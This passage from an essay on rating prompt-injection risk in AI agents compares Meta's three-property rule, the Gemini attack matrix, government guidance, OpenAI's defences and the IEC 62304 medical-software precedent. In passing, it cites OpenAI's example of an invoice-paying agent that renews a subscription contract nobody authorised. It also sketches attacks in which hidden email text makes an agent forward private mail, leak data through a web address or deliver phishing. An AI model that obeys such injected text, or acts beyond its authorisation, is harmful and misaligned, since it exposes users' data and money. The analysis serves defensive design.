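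An agent that needs all three properties should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. The most damaging attacks depend on all three, because the attacker's text gets in through A, reaches something valuable through B and does its damage through C. Removing any one property blocks these attacks, even if the model follows every instruction the attacker wrote.

In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), Willison welcomed the rule because property C also covers harmful actions, while his earlier test, the "lethal trifecta", covered only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied, in a comment that Glama (2025) reproduces, that B is meant to include every sensitive system. An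 agent without B can therefore act only where nothing important is at stake. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The rule counts properties within one session, so an attacker can use long-term memory to get around it. The attacker could plant an instruction during a session without C and have it take effect in a later session that has C. Developers can prevent this by treating the memory as untrustworthy input.

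### One email agent with different permissions

Meta's example is an agent that reads a user's incoming email, searches the inbox for context and sends replies, so it has all three properties. An attacker sends a spam email with hidden instructions for the agent to collect private messages and forward them. Nassi and colleagues rate the impact of stolen email as critical, and in their matrix, critical impact at the top feasibility level is a critical risk.

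The table below applies their six-factor scale and matrix to four versions of this agent. In one column, we fix the feasibility of the whole attack at the top level. In the other, we assume only that the model obeys any text it reads, and we still rate what the attacker and the victim have to do.

| Version of the agent | Worst remaining outcome | Impact | Risk if the whole attack is fixed at the top | Risk if only the injection is assumed to work |
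|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties | Private email goes to the attacker | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| User approves every message | Summary contains a phishing link | Critical | Critical | Very high |
| User approves every message, and summaries contain no links | Summary is false | Minor | Medium | Medium |
| Agent reads only trusted senders | Private email goes to the attacker | Critical | Critical | Very high |

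Requiring approval removes C and stops the theft if the user notices private email in a draft, but Meta warns that people may confirm without reading. The agent can still show the user a phishing link, which has the same critical impact, so the fixed rating doesn't change until the developer also removes links. The rating in the other column improves somewhat with approval alone, because phishing works only if the victim then enters a password.

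Restricting the agent to trusted senders removes A, so an attacker first has to take over a friend's account. If that requires the friend's password (1) and up to a month (1), the average on the six-factor scale falls from 2.5 to 2.0, or "likely". The hijacked agent could still do the same things. A rating that fixes the whole attack at the highest level therefore doesn't reflect the protection gained by satisfying Meta's rule.

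Removing B is hardly possible for this product. Ayzenberg's definition counts the user's email account as a sensitive system, so an agent that can send from it still has B. Meta's own example of an agent without B runs in a test environment.

David C recommends a stricter privilege rule than Meta's. It would not let the agent search the inbox while a stranger's email is in its context, even if the user approves every outgoing message. The agent could summarise that email and do little else.

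### Guidance published in 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs record only the trusted agent's activity.

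The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the email agent even after it loses the power to send, because it still reads private messages. Yet they also tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by likelihood, as well as by impact and reversibility. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the NCSC repeated much of this advice in August 2026 and urged organisations to keep the ability to shut agents down.

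OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) proposes three measures for comparing agents. Applied to the email agent, they give:

| Measure | Agent sends freely | User approves every message |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface: what the agent can read, do and contact | Whole inbox, any recipient | Whole inbox, drafts |
| Effective blast radius: harm still possible with the controls in force | Disclosure of any private email | False summaries, and disclosure by any route that needs no approval |
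| Maximum completed effect: worst result before another independent decision | Private email reaches the attacker | A misleading summary or a draft |

In the middle row, approval covers only sending. The agent has already read the private messages, and OpenAI points out that they might leak through another permitted route. In the Gemini study, for instance, the assistant leaked stolen meeting titles by opening a web address that contained them.

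A list of tools is also a poor guide to what an agent should be able to do with them. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices finds that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract.

### The precedent in medical software

Engineers have made this kind of assumption before. According to the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, experts didn't agree on how to determine the probability of software failure with traditional statistics. The standard required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that software would depart from its specification if a hazard could result.

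The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device manufacturers, criticises this rule because it makes almost every risk unacceptable. Suppose a program might display the wrong drug. If assessors treat that failure as certain, the risk depends on how likely it is that nobody notices the error and that the drug harms the patient. These probabilities are well below 100%, but usually not low enough to make the risk acceptable.

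Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standards group, says the assumption was meant only for assigning a safety class, which determines how strictly a manufacturer has to develop the software. The 2015 amendment made this explicit. Manufacturers still set the probability of failure to 1 when they choose the class, but they may use realistic estimates in the rest of the risk analysis. BSI, the British standards body, describes the amended classification as risk-based.

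A draft second edition of IEC 62304, which the committee withdrew around the start of 2022, kept the sentence about a probability of 1. A newer draft replaces the three safety classes with two levels of rigour, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the second edition may not appear until 2029, after the committee received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft.

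This history supports a narrow version of the assumption. The standard fixes the probability of the software failure, but not of the steps that follow. An engineer can likewise assume that the model obeys the injected text without assuming that the attacker can deliver it or that the victim will type in a password. IEC 62304 also lets manufacturers lower the safety class only through safeguards outside the software, much as David C looks for safeguards outside the model.

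The assumption may suit injections better than the software faults it was written for. The Johner Institute thinks a manufacturer that properly develops and tests new software can assume the software fails in at most one use in 100. Such an estimate works when failures turn up in ordinary use, but an attacker searches for the inputs that cause them.

### What a fixed level does to the risk matrix

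In the matrix from the Gemini study, the "very likely" row has a different risk level, from low to critical, for each of the five levels of impact. No other row does. In the "unlikely" row, for example, severe and critical impacts both give a medium risk. Fixing feasibility at the top level therefore preserves the ranking by impact better than fixing it at any other level. The top row of the vehicle standard's example matrix also has a different risk level for each of its four levels of impact.

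If every attack is assumed to succeed, attacks with equal impact get the same rating. Of the 14 attacks on Gemini, only phishing would be rated differently. It would become a critical risk, like the video call, the opened window, the email theft and the worm, although it requires more from the victim.

An engineer could separate some of these attacks with a finer impact scale. The worm can spread to the victim's contacts and steal emails that the victim can't recall, whereas the open window exposes one home and the victim can close it. OpenAI suggests asking which outcomes are irreversible and which would be hard to detect afterwards. Ratings based on these questions would reflect differences in harm, but still not differences in effort.

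Nassi and colleagues assumed five defences, but these would not lower any of the risks if feasibility were fixed for the whole attack. If the engineer assumes only that the model is hijacked, defences that restrict its actions, such as asking the user before a window opens, can still lower the risks. A filter for suspicious text would not lower them under either assumption, because both imply that the attack gets past it.

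Impact ratings may also fail to distinguish between very capable agents. OpenAI notes that an agent in a web browser can take many of the actions its user can, so a successful attack could forward email, send money or delete files. If the worst case is critical for every such agent, engineers who rank them by worst case will get the same tie they were trying to avoid.

### A defence that cuts success from 50% to 1%

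Critics of a fixed level can point to defences that work well but don't restrict the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that succeeded 50% of the time in testing. If new training reduced that to 1%, far fewer users would lose data, but the rating would stay the same. A company that bases its security budget on these ratings would then have little reason to pay for the training.

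OpenAI relies on both kinds of defence. It advises developers to limit the damage in case manipulation succeeds, but reports that most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. If an attempt succeeds, a separate check looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

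To explain the limits, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps the amount each customer can receive. The hypothetical figures below show how much 1,000 dishonest customers could get from such an agent if each tries once and asks for the maximum.

| Defence | Loss from ordinary attacks | Loss if attackers adapt and 90% succeed |
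|---|---|---|
| None: 50% succeed, $500 cap | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Better training: 1% succeed, $500 cap | $5,000 | $450,000 |
| Lower cap: 50% succeed, $20 cap | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Both: 1% succeed, $20 cap | $200 | $18,000 |

Against ordinary attacks, better training saves slightly more than the lower cap, so a rating that ignores training is misleading. Once attackers adapt, only the lower cap still saves anything. The 90% assumption is pessimistic but not arbitrary, since Willison reports that researchers beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

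A cap helps only if the company enforces it outside the model and an attacker can't collect the maximum repeatedly under new names. It also prevents the agent from settling an honest customer's claim for $300.

### When to assume success and when to measure

Assuming the attack succeeds makes most sense when a single success would do serious, irreversible harm and the attacker can keep trying without being noticed. The email agent that sends freely is one such case, since a leaked message can't be recalled and sending another spam email takes the attacker almost no effort. Even if only 1% of emails worked, an attacker who sent 100 would have up to a 63% chance of at least one success. The assumption is also reasonable early in a design, when there is no product to test and permissions are still easy to change.

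Measuring feasibility is more useful when each attacker gets few attempts and the losses are small, reversible and spread over many users. If 1,000 people each receive one malicious message, cutting the success rate from 50% to 1% reduces the expected number of victims from 500 to 10. An engineer also needs measurements to choose between two filters for the same product, or when people use the product because of the risky permission. For example, a car assistant that reads messages aloud has to process text from strangers.

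A team can also use the two approaches for different decisions about the same system. When deciding whether to let the email agent send messages without approval, it could assume that an attack will succeed. Once it has settled the agent's permissions, it could compare filters by how often attackers who know how each filter works still get a false summary through.
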